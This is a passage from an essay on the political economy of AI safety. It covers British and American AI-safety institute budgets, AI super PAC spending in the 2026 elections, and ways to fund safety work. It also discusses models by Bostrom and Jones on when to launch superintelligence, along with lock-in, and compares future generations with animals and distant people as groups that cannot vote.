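Britain's AISI has a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, and about 60 times as large relative to GDP. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a lower ratio, with AISI having almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both ratios are the opposite of what one would expect if free-riding explained the shortfall. A simple model of free-riding predicts that Britain would leave the testing of AI systems to the United States, which has an economy about eight times as large and is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

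Perhaps the United States is the free rider. Transformer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Americans who use those models are safer because of work that British taxpayers paid for. But this doesn't seem to be deliberate, since Obernolte and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, both say that CAISI could use more money.

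AISI also gives Britain prestige that other countries can't share. techUK values the institute for giving Britain credibility and influence abroad, and ministers say they want the country to lead the world in AI safety. A government may pay for such prestige even if it gives foreigners' safety no weight. American spending has a national purpose too, since Congress told NIST to evaluate Chinese as well as American AI capabilities.

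Free-riding could still help explain why both countries spend so little. Even Britain spends a tiny fraction of what it would if it counted the benefits to everyone else.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. One, Leading the Future, wants light national rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and has received money from donors including Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei.

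The industry's side did not outspend its critics in this contest. NDTV Profit reports that Public First, on the critics' side, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future, on the industry's side, spent at least $54 million. Their combined spending could fund CAISI for more than eleven years.

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's (41 of 48, compared with 10 of 17), but many of them were in safe seats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. One was Senator Darline Graham, who, despite $4.8 million from two pro-industry committees, lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

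Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the spending through election records. According to the summary of his findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general elections. Of the money for the primaries, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and lost his race for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

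Election wins may not reflect the main effect of this money. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argues that Leading the Future meant to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety altogether. Election results would not show whether a legislator quietly dropped a bill after seeing what happened to Bores.

The wealthiest people in technology also gave much more outside the two networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report $116 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, mainly to Republicans, and about $224 million from Elon Musk in Texas alone. These donors have many interests besides AI, so not all of this money should be counted as spending against safety rules.

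The people who benefit from AI safety have hardly organised themselves. Much of Public First's money comes from Anthropic, an AI company, and its wealthy co-founder. They may sincerely want safer AI and may also gain if stricter rules bind their competitors. If Anthropic stopped donating, it is not obvious who would replace its money.

Organised money explains weak rules better than it explains small budgets. The networks' biggest dispute is whether Congress should pass a single AI law that overrides state laws. Companies have a fair reason to want one, since fifty different rulebooks are expensive to follow, but a weak national law could override stronger state ones. Lau and colleagues describe a proposed version of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill.

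Some of the industry, however, has pushed for more public funding. techUK asked the British government to give AISI more money and was pleased when it did. This makes sense for companies because public testing can reassure their customers, and taxpayers pay for it.

### What officials doubt

British ministers publicly acknowledge the danger. Their 2026 Budget stated that the risks increase as AI becomes more capable and more widely used.

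American officials have mostly doubted what more money would buy. Kratsios told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more in the private sector. Obernolte proposed raising its budget to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly how much it would need. Their caution is reasonable, but it is a weak argument for staying at $10 million. Higher salaries are among the easier things to fund with a larger budget. If employing one expert costs $500,000 a year, $10 million would pay for only twenty, with nothing left for computers.

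Some of CAISI's troubles have little to do with money. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. No law obliges companies or the rest of the government to act on CAISI's findings, so a much larger budget might pay for many more tests that they could ignore. None of the five explanations quite covers this, because officials can believe in a danger and still not want an independent body reporting on it.

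People born in 2100 will still have no vote in 2027, so if the new Congress raises CAISI's budget sharply that year, the earlier shortfall was probably due to particular politicians or a lack of attention.

### How much counting future people would add

In the earlier worked example, counting future people as well as voters raised spending from 60 units to 160. If American officials multiplied CAISI's budget by the same factor, it would rise from $10 million to about $27 million, well short of what Obernolte already thinks it needs.

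If there will instead be 10,000 future people for each person alive and the government counts each of them fully, the same reasoning multiplies the budget by about 10,000, to $100 billion, and missing votes look like an enormous cause of the shortfall. But this calculation assumes that the government ignores nearly all of what its own voters would gain from safety while responding faithfully to people who do not yet exist. It is much easier to imagine a government that learns to serve its current voters first.

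### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

How much free-riding matters and who should pay depend on the kind of safety. Blomquist and colleagues describe two kinds of good that fall between private goods, such as bread, and pure public goods. Fish in the open ocean are a common good, because nobody can keep other boats away and each catch leaves fewer fish. Access to a satellite network is a club good, because the owner can exclude people who don't pay, but one more user takes nothing away from the others.

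AI safety includes several kinds of goods. A lower chance of human extinction is a public good in the full sense. A filter that stops a bank's chatbot from revealing account details mainly benefits the bank and its customers, so the bank will pay for it. An expert tester's time is more like a private good, because she can't spend the same afternoon examining two systems.

Knowledge about safety can be a public good or a club good, depending on whether its owner shares it. If a laboratory discovers a way to detect when a model is lying, every other laboratory can use the method once it is published, but only the discoverer's own models become safer if it stays secret. Governments face the same choice. When the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, it turned a public good into something closer to a club good, available only to officials.

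There can be good reasons for secrecy. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures also make AI more capable, or work only on very capable systems, so sharing them could spread abilities with military uses. A detailed report on how testers got a model to help design a virus would be useful to other testers, but also to people trying to make a virus.

### Who could pay

Calling safety a public good doesn't imply that taxpayers should fund it. Clean air is a public good, but we still expect a factory to pay for the filter on its own chimney. Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating safety as everyone's responsibility must not make the leading developers less accountable. Taxpayers are the natural source of funding for work that companies have no reason to do or should not do themselves, such as independent testing.

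Donors can move faster than governments and fund research that no voter has heard of. Brown Political Review objects that this lets a few rich people decide which dangers get attention in a democracy. Gifts from AI companies raise a sharper version of this concern. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is contributing. The laboratory may do excellent work with the credits, but it might hesitate to publish something that embarrassed the two companies.

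A tax would raise money from companies without letting them choose how to spend it. Jones ends his paper on safety spending by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems, should fund safety research. A 1% tax on all US investment in AI would raise about $3 billion a year, roughly 300 times CAISI's budget. Companies would pass some of the cost on to customers and might build some data centers abroad.

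A government could instead require laboratories to devote more of their computing power to safety. Gan asks whether that power should come from serving customers or from research on more capable systems. Taking it from customers would make their service slower or scarcer, but new capabilities would still arrive on schedule. Taking it from research would give safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers would wait longer for better models and for the chips that research would later have freed up.

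Gan finds that the better source depends on what happens to those chips. In his main scenario, the capacity should come from customers alone if they would get more than about 64% of all computing power once the most capable system is finished, and from both customers and research if they would get less. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, mostly early on, the chance of losing control of AI in this model falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Gan assumes the starting probabilities of 75% and 25% and does not offer them as forecasts.

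The answer also depends on how a laboratory uses its computing power now. Gan cites one laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. He calculates that it is cheaper for such a laboratory to take the computing power from research, whatever happens to the chips afterwards. More capable systems would then arrive later.

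## Where present and future people may disagree about the pace of AI

A rule that moves computing power from AI research to safety makes more capable systems arrive later. Some people who die during the delay might have lived if those systems had brought better medicine sooner. Someone born in 2100 loses little from the delay, and gains if it makes AI safer. Voters and future people can therefore agree on how much to spend on safety but disagree on how fast AI should develop.

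### Risking death for a longer life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if they consider only their own lives. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation isn't safe, because the disease will kill the patient anyway. The same is true of doing without superintelligence, since about 170,000 people die every day.

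His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. An average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, better medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

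(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the highest risk worth taking is 33%, or 67% if life would also be twice as good. The model is also based only on averages. Someone who prefers 40 fairly secure years to a 3% chance of 1,400 isn't making a mistake, and Bostrom allows for such caution in later versions of the model.

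### How long people alive today should wait

Governments and companies could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom calculates the best delay for an average living person by weighing the danger of dying before the launch against the danger of dying because of it. If the risk starts at p and safety work lowers it at a steady rate r, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)]

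Here m is the yearly death rate today (1/40, or 2.5%) and n is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the average person should want to launch at once. The table applies the formula to several cases. A fall of 10% a year means that a 50% risk drops to 45% in the first year.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
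|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If safety work goes very well, the risk soon becomes small and there is no need to wait long before launching advanced AI. If it goes very badly, waiting does little to reduce the risk, so people do better to launch while they are still alive to benefit, unless the risk is extremely high.

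If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the average person should want to launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%. Another year of safety work would lower it by about two percentage points. But that person would also have about a 2% chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded.

Bostrom then changes several assumptions, and his formulas give the effect of each on this case. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises to 11.3 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. Adding the typical dislike of risk measured by health economists raises it to a little over eight years.

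Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) but before they release it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to pause at that stage for a few months or years, and often to hurry to reach it. If developers can also run informative safety tests, they should launch sooner when a system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing.

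### What waiting is worth to future people

These delays are best on a person-affecting view. Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) instead took an impersonal view, which also counts people who might never be born, and argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which criticises his approach to the long-term future, quotes him as saying that reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for some utilitarians.

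Suppose humanity has 700,000 years left. Delaying advanced AI by 7,000 years would use up at most 1% of that future, so the delay could be worth accepting if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. An average living person should wait only about five months for the same reduction, since waiting that long already carries a 1% risk of death.

Other things could go wrong in 7,000 years. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters bring a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. For the sake of future people, it would then be worth waiting about ten years to lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. That is still about 25 times as long as an average living person should wait.

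Putting this 0.1% into Bostrom's formula in place of the individual death rate gives the best delay for humanity as a whole. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that delay is about 38 years.

| | Launch after 9.4 years | Launch after 38 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI at launch | 19% | 1% |
| Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | 81% | 95% |
| Chance that an average person alive today lives to benefit | 64% | 39% |

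The longer delay makes humanity much safer, but it greatly reduces the chance that people alive today will have very long lives. Future people's lack of a vote may therefore matter more for the pace of AI than for safety budgets. In Jones's baseline budget for safety, people who ignored future generations still bought about three-quarters of the protection justified by counting those generations. Extra spending cost them money but also made them safer. By contrast, delay beyond 9.4 years worsens present people's own survival prospects.

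Borrowing can't settle this disagreement, because future taxpayers can repay a loan for safety research but can't do anything for someone who died waiting for a cure. Ordinary medicine could do more to bring the two sides together. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, without AGI, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, which would expose them to less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

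The 38-year figure assumes that researchers keep making AI safer for decades. If they run out of ideas after five years, future people also gain little from further delay. Anyone who agrees with Tännsjö that people who never exist lose nothing can reject the longer delay even if the research goes well.

### When longer lives justify larger risks

Counting future people does not always favour caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. In one version, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone at the start. If extra income stays fairly valuable as people get richer, a risk of up to 35% is worth taking. If its value falls faster, as is more commonly assumed, the limit is about 5%. Even immediate, unlimited income would raise this limit only to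 about 7%, because more income soon adds little to people's wellbeing.

Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises from about 5% to 29%.

Jones then gives the future more weight in the version of the model with unlimited income. If AI doesn't affect lifespans, the acceptable risk of extinction falls from about 7% to 3%, since there is more to lose. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%. Later generations would also live longer, so including them adds to the benefits as well as the losses. If the same number of people are born each year and AI would double all their lifespans, a utilitarian who counts every generation equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

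The result depends on treating AI as a choice between now and never. If waiting 38 years would lower the risk from 50% to 1%, later generations could have their long lives with much less danger. Jones notes that delaying the use of AI until its risk can be lowered may be best. Future people therefore have a strong interest in superintelligence arriving safely, but much less interest than present people in when it arrives.

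Jones's calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the risk they accept.

### Do living people care only about their own lives?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's model leaves out much of what living people want. Suppose a pollster asked people what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström expects most would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1%. He has no survey to support this, though it seems a reasonable guess. But a refusal would be hard to interpret, because people might not believe that AI could let anyone live to 1,000.

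Häggström also cares about future generations, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Bostrom does discuss concern for living relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a slower launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want a faster one for hers. Her concern for great-great-grandchildren who are not yet born may also lead her to want to wait, but they have no preferences yet that could offset hers.

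In a modified version of Bostrom's model, if people valued humanity's survival as highly as their own chance to live for 1,400 years, they would wait about 16 years in the earlier example instead of 9.4. That is still much shorter than the 38-year wait that would be best for humanity as a whole.

The preferred launch date also depends on age. In the same example, a 70-year-old who expects to live another 15 years should want to launch after about two and a half years. A ten-year-old with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years, and probably longer, since the formula assumes a constant death rate and few people die in childhood or early adulthood. Because children can't vote, voters who followed only their own interests would choose a faster pace than the living population as a whole would want.

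Bostrom argues that poor or ill people should generally want an earlier launch too, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually shorten the delay. Jones similarly finds that people with low incomes should be more willing to gamble on AI for higher living standards. Non-voters may therefore disagree with one another. For example, a poor farmer in another country could want AI sooner than people born in the next century would.

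Somebody could reply that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life and has no strong claim to centuries more. This argument would favour the young and a longer delay. Bostrom suspects that extra years seem less valuable after 70 mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

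Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause could drive AI development into military programmes or less careful countries. Häggström thinks this kind of disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and he dreads policymakers reading the paper. Working out what a moral view implies is useful even if few people fully accept it. But a minister who remembers only the 97% figure will have badly misunderstood what she can conclude from the model.

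### Who should consent?

Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He considered requiring everyone's consent but thought this would amount to a complete ban. Majority consent would give people a say even if they live far from the companies building AI, but it would protect future people only if enough of the living majority cared about them.

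People who argue publicly about the pace of AI often speak for "everyone" or "humanity", which hides disagreement between generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. Both statements could be true of people alive today, but only the first describes a threat to the existence of later generations.

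Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns of many dangers in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, but Häggström reads it as a case for moving fast. In the essay's final paragraph, Amodei hopes that humanity will find the strength to prevail and writes that there is "no time to lose". This is clearly true for someone who has cancer now, but much less clear for humanity as a species.

### Decisions that later people could not undo

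A fast transition could also harm future people without killing anyone, if it leads to lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two main ways this could happen.

A government might use AGI to enforce a constitution permanently. Human officials die, and their successors may want something different. But an AI system could keep exact copies of itself in many places and compare them with the original to check that its goals had not changed.

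Groups might also divide up space. Star systems are so far apart that the owners of one might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. If so, the first division of territory and the values of the first settlers could last indefinitely.

The paper judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, though it offers no calculation to support this. It lists several decisions that could bind successors:

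- what goals developers give the first AGI systems
- how any world government is set up
- what rights digital beings have
- who may claim resources in space
- whether the most powerful countries remain democratic

Some of these decisions could matter before AGI exists. A dictator might seize power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then get AGI in time to stay in power for good.

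*Beyond Existential Risk* mainly argues against what Bostrom calls Maxipok, the principle that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Maxipok makes sense if the future will almost certainly be either extremely good or nearly worthless. Bostrom has suggested that this might be true because any sufficiently good civilisation would gradually approach the best possible one.

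*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator could learn what is right and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. Groups with different values could also each control part of the future, so some resources might be used well and others wasted. The future could then fall anywhere between very good and nearly worthless.

Protecting humanity can come at future people's expense. In one of the paper's examples, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk that terrorists kill everyone this century with engineered germs, but it would also permanently reduce the value of the future by 5% because there would be less freedom and diversity. The world government is the worse choice in this example because it would secure 95% of the future's value, while accepting the risk would give an expected 99%.

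Suppose the loss of freedom would begin only after fifty years. Most present voters would get the protection and few would live under the harsher rules, so present voters would have a selfish reason to choose the world government. Unlike in most decisions about safety budgets, voters here could understand their own interests perfectly and still leave future people worse off.

### Adapting old institutions or inventing new ones

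Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, think that people who worry about lock-in underestimate markets and democracy. They point out that one influential argument for lock-in assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power, and no such institution has ever existed. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights help prevent one from forming.

Goldstein and Salib compare today's warnings about AI with those of Karl Marx, who noticed real problems in industrial economies, such as pressure on wages, and concluded that capitalism would have to end. He did not foresee that growth and the welfare state would make workers much better off. Goldstein and Salib therefore want to adapt existing institutions to AI, sometimes radically. For example, if AI systems could vote, someone rich enough to run millions of copies might be able to buy an election. The law could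 prevent this by limiting AI systems' total share of the vote.

Goldstein and Salib are wary of the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would stay safe and debate its values before making irreversible choices. Some supporters think this could be worth spending centuries on. Goldstein and Salib note that even 3% growth a year would make the economy about 360 times larger after two centuries. A society that wanted to finish debating before such a large change would therefore have to prevent even ordinary growth, which would probably require illiberal rules.

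They also consider a small, well-meaning group that wants to seize power for the sake of the long-term future. Suppose the takeover has a 20% chance of achieving half of the best possible value, while keeping democracy is certain to achieve 45% of it. The takeover is then worth 10% of the best possible value on average. These numbers are invented, but anyone who proposes to suspend democracy for future people's benefit should say how likely the plan is to work.

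Their best argument on behalf of future people is that democracies can correct mistakes. Voters don't need to know which AI policy is best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove the government. People born in 2100 can do this too if they still have free elections. They could then speak for themselves, which appointing a trustee today cannot make possible.

This doesn't help with extinction, or with choices that later voters can't reverse. Goldstein and Salib argue that the first owners in space need not stay in control, because trade moves resources to the people who can use them best. Standard Oil no longer dominates its industry, but the American government had to break it up, and perhaps no government could do the same to the owners of a distant star system.

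Markets also respond only to people who can buy things. Goldstein and Salib accept that investors today usually don't care about people in the distant future. They hope longer lives would make investors more patient, but recognise that selfish investors would still prefer benefits they could keep for themselves.

The case against lock-in is weakest if AGI gives its owner an advantage that no ruler has had before, because past experience with elections and courts would then be a poor guide. The case also largely assumes that AGI will emerge in today's liberal democracies, and that they will still be liberal democracies by then.

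### Pauses that could become permanent

Slowing AI could give people more time to decide well, and *Beyond Existential Risk* lists it as one way to improve decisions before lock-in. A pause also leaves part of the decision to people who can't vote yet. If a government decides in ten years whether to launch AGI, today's ten-year-olds could help elect it.

But a pause could also bind future people. Bostrom warns that a temporary ban might become permanent and deprive them of everything superintelligence could offer, or that enforcing one might require a dangerously powerful state. He thinks an international ban is especially likely to last too long, since AI development could not continue anywhere else. A pause by the leading developer carries less of this danger because it normally ends when a competitor catches up, which might take only a few months.

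An expiry date would reduce the danger of a permanent ban. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that major international laws and treaties include clauses requiring later governments to reauthorise them, especially in areas such as digital rights and space. A treaty to slow AI could likewise lapse after ten years unless governments renewed it. Voters at that time could keep the pause if AI was still too dangerous, or end it if safety research had succeeded.

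## How far the comparison with animals and distant people holds

People born in 2150 cannot yet tell anyone how today's governments treated them. Animals and distant people also lack votes in the countries that build advanced AI, but they already live with those countries' decisions. If governments neglect these groups because they can't vote, that is a reason to expect governments to neglect future people too.

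Future generations have a lot in common with animals and people in distant countries. All three groups can gain or lose a great deal from decisions made in Washington or London, and none can vote the decision-makers out. A politician loses no votes by ignoring a pig, a farmer in Malawi or someone who will be born in 2150. Farmers keep many animals in cages too small to turn around in, and rich countries spend about a quarter of 1% of their income on foreign aid.

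Krznaric (2019) writes in *Have We Colonised The Future?* that we treat the future "like a distant colonial outpost devoid of people", where we dump nuclear waste, public debt and technological risk. He calls this attitude *tempus nullius*, or empty time, by analogy with *terra nullius*, or nobody's land, the doctrine Britain relied on when it colonised Australia, although people already lived there. In extracts reprinted in A/UK's *We urgently need "a politics for future generations"*, he says that future generations lack a vote just as slaves and women once did. Krznaric (2020) adds in *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?* that politicians get few rewards for considering citizens who are not here to vote.

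The philosopher William MacAskill has also compared future people with women before suffrage, and he recognises an important difference. A man who wanted to help women in 1870 could campaign for their right to vote, and women could then speak for themselves, but no campaign can give people born in 2150 a vote today.

### Six questions about each group

A comparison predicts well only if the groups are alike in whatever causes the neglect. Six questions help to check this.

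| Question | Future people | Animals | Distant people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the group exist whatever is decided? | No | Those alive now do, but most farm animals of the future may not | Yes |
| Can it say what it wants? | No | Partly, through behaviour | Yes |
| Does the same good also protect voters? | Usually, if it prevents a catastrophe | Seldom | Often for catastrophes, less often for aid |
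| Do its interests conflict with voters' consumption? | A little over safety budgets, more over debt and delay | Often, because voters eat meat and eggs | Somewhat, because aid costs money |
| Do some voters identify with it? | Yes, but less with each later generation | Strongly with pets, weakly with hens | Yes, especially migrants and their families |
| Can it later reward, punish or judge? | It can judge, but only after the decision-makers are dead | No | Yes, through trade, treaties and alliances |

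Women before suffrage resembled distant people more than future people. They already existed, could say what they wanted, and could embarrass a government with public marches. Unlike most distant people, they also lived with voters.

### People who exist only because of the decision

The first question brings back the non-identity problem, which is that people who owe their existence to a policy can't say it made them worse off. Suppose a government chooses fast AI development. A nurse in Leeds loses her job to an AI system, retrains in Glasgow, and has a daughter with a man she meets there. If the policy also leaves the world of 2180 less free, though life there is still worth living, the government seems to have done something wrong. But the daughter's descendants have no complaint of their own, because they would not exist under a slower policy.

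Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to make the problem famous, thought such a choice could be worse even if it was worse for nobody. He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, the worse outcome is the one in which those who live have worse lives. This principle helps with choices between futures with similar numbers of people, but it doesn't settle how bad extinction would be, because far fewer people would then ever live.

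Future people's complaints are hard to explain because the policies they might object to can also affect who is born. Women denied the vote in 1910 did not have this difficulty, and neither does a Peruvian who falls ill today because of another country's carelessness, but farm animals do. A chicken raised for meat lives only about six weeks, so almost any new law comes too late for the chickens alive when it passes. If everyone stopped eating chicken, the next generation would not get better lives, because farmers would not breed it.

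Voters seem able to care about future beings without first solving the non-identity problem. Californians voted in November 2008 to give egg-laying hens more room, but the law took effect only in January 2015. Egg farms usually replace their hens within two or three years, so the hens that stood to benefit had not hatched when people voted. Many voters probably pictured the hens alive at the time, but they still accepted a cost for animals that did not yet exist.

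### Can anyone represent animals?

Animals can't instruct a representative, but people can learn a good deal about what is good for animals by observing them. A farmer can see a pig struggling against the bars of its crate, and a researcher can offer hens two kinds of floor and record which they choose.

Vink (2019), in *The open society and its animals*, discusses whether this is enough for political representation. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought that someone who acts for beings without a will or judgement of their own is taking care of them, as a parent does, rather than representing them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that trustees and lawyers already represent small children, who can't give directions either. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, writing about future people, proposed a modest standard in which a representative has to make "better than random" judgements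 about the group's interests and how policies will affect them.

A trustee for hens could easily do better than random when deciding on the size of cages. A trustee for people born in 2150 could do so on some questions, since those people will presumably want clean air and a government they can remove. It is much less clear whether the trustee could do better than random on how fast AI should develop.

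Vink lists five further difficulties for anyone who accepts that animals can have representatives:

- what the representatives should ask for
- how to stop them abusing their position
- how much power they should have
- how to limit the costs to democracy
- how to deal with animals whose interests conflict

All of these apply to future people as well. Chickens outnumber humans, so their trustees would control a parliament with seats in proportion to population. If there will be 10,000 future people for each person alive, the same rule would give present voters almost no seats.

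Donaldson's *Where politics fails* gives an example of how interests can conflict. A group of orcas known as J-pod lives off the west coast of North America and feeds mainly on chinook salmon. A trustee for J-pod would want more salmon in the sea, and a trustee for the salmon would presumably want fewer orcas.

Donaldson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka would represent particular communities of animals instead of animals in general. Domesticated animals would count as citizens of the societies they live in. Wild animals such as the orcas would have something like sovereignty, including an effective veto over boat traffic and fishing that threatened them. Raccoons and other animals that live among people without belonging to anyone would share cities on negotiated terms. This scheme accounts for the differences among animals, but a human would still have to decide when the orcas wanted to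 use their veto, so Vink's questions about how to choose such people and keep them honest still apply.

Animals could also gain legal protection without political representatives, for example through a constitutional duty to consider their welfare. Donaldson is sceptical of existing provisions. Several constitutional documents recognise that animals are sentient or have dignity, but their drafters worded them carefully so that people could go on using animals as before. Vink is more hopeful about democracy and sees no sign that any other political system would treat animals better.

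### What voters do when someone asks them directly

Donaldson thinks animals gain from politics only as a side effect of human interests, such as dog owners wanting a park. Ballot measures offer a way to test this, because voters decide them directly, without politicians. Wisch (2016) collects the results of earlier American measures in *State Ballot Measures, Propositions, and Citizen Initiatives (1998 to Present)*, and UC Law SF (2018) gives the figures for California's Proposition 12.

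| Place and year | What the measure would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2002 | Let pregnant pigs turn around | 54% |
| Arizona, 2006 | Let pregnant pigs and veal calves turn around | 61% |
| California, 2008 | Extend similar rules to egg-laying hens | 63% |
| California, 2018 | Set new standards and ban the sale of products that break them | 62.7% |
| Denver, 2024 | Close the city's only slaughterhouse | 36% |
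| Sonoma County, 2024 | Phase out or shrink large animal farms | About 15% in early returns |

Vote Smart also records that Massachusetts voters passed a measure on farm animals in 2016. It resembled California's rules and applied to eggs, veal and pork from other states too.

These results are hard to explain if voters care only about themselves. A Californian gets almost nothing from a hen's ability to spread her wings, and may pay more for eggs. Voters were also willing to do what their legislators had not, so voters' indifference can't fully explain the neglect of farm animals. Meat and egg producers are organised, unlike hens, and this problem is familiar from the politics of AI safety.

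A ballot measure also lets people share the cost. One shopper who buys more expensive eggs does very little for hens in general, but a law makes every shopper contribute. Players in Hauser and colleagues' game protected the shared resource for a similar reason once a vote bound everyone.

But voters' generosity has clear limits. Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309* reports that the slaughterhouse kills nearly half a million lambs a year and employs more than 160 people. An operations manager there told reporters that her colleagues were scared of losing their jobs. In Sonoma County, both main parties opposed Measure J, which would have affected an estimated 21 farms, according to CBS News' *Sonoma County's Measure J ban on large animal farms*. The measure's supporters complained that opponents had outspent them eight to one.

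In Oregon, campaigners wanted a vote in November 2026 on banning nearly all killing of animals, including hunting, fishing and livestock farming. Shumway (2026), in *Oregon initiative that would have banned most killing of animals*, reports that they collected 104,262 valid signatures but needed 117,173. This was the closest any version of the proposal had come to the ballot.

The measures that passed let people keep eating much the same food at a somewhat higher price, while those that failed would have closed businesses. The pattern is rough because it draws on different places and years, and because campaigners choose to fight where they think they can win. Voters also treat hunting differently from farming. In 2014, 88% of Mississippi voters supported a constitutional right to hunt and fish, while Michigan voters rejected two laws allowing wolf hunting.

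Even a successful measure may not last. In April 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a farm bill with a provision that would undercut Proposition 12 by limiting states' power to set standards for farms elsewhere. Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026) reports that the main American veterinary association supports the change, arguing that California's rules are unscientific and make it harder for vets to provide the care animals need. The Senate's agriculture committee left the provision out of its version, and Congress had not settled the matter by the end of November.

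Farmers in other states had no vote on Proposition 12 either, though it determines which pork they can sell in California. Under the all-affected principle, both the farmers and the pigs have a complaint. But some of the farmers want to keep the law. IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026) describes a Missouri farmer who gets about 5% more for pigs he sells in California and fears losing that market. His pigs have a political ally because better conditions are good for his business, which is closer to what Donaldson would expect.

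### Human survival may not be good for animals

Everyone in the earlier worked example gained from more AI safety, but animals may not. Donaldson imagines that all humans disappear overnight. This would be very good for orcas, who would have quiet water and more fish, but probably bad for Toronto's raccoons, who depend on what humans build and throw away.

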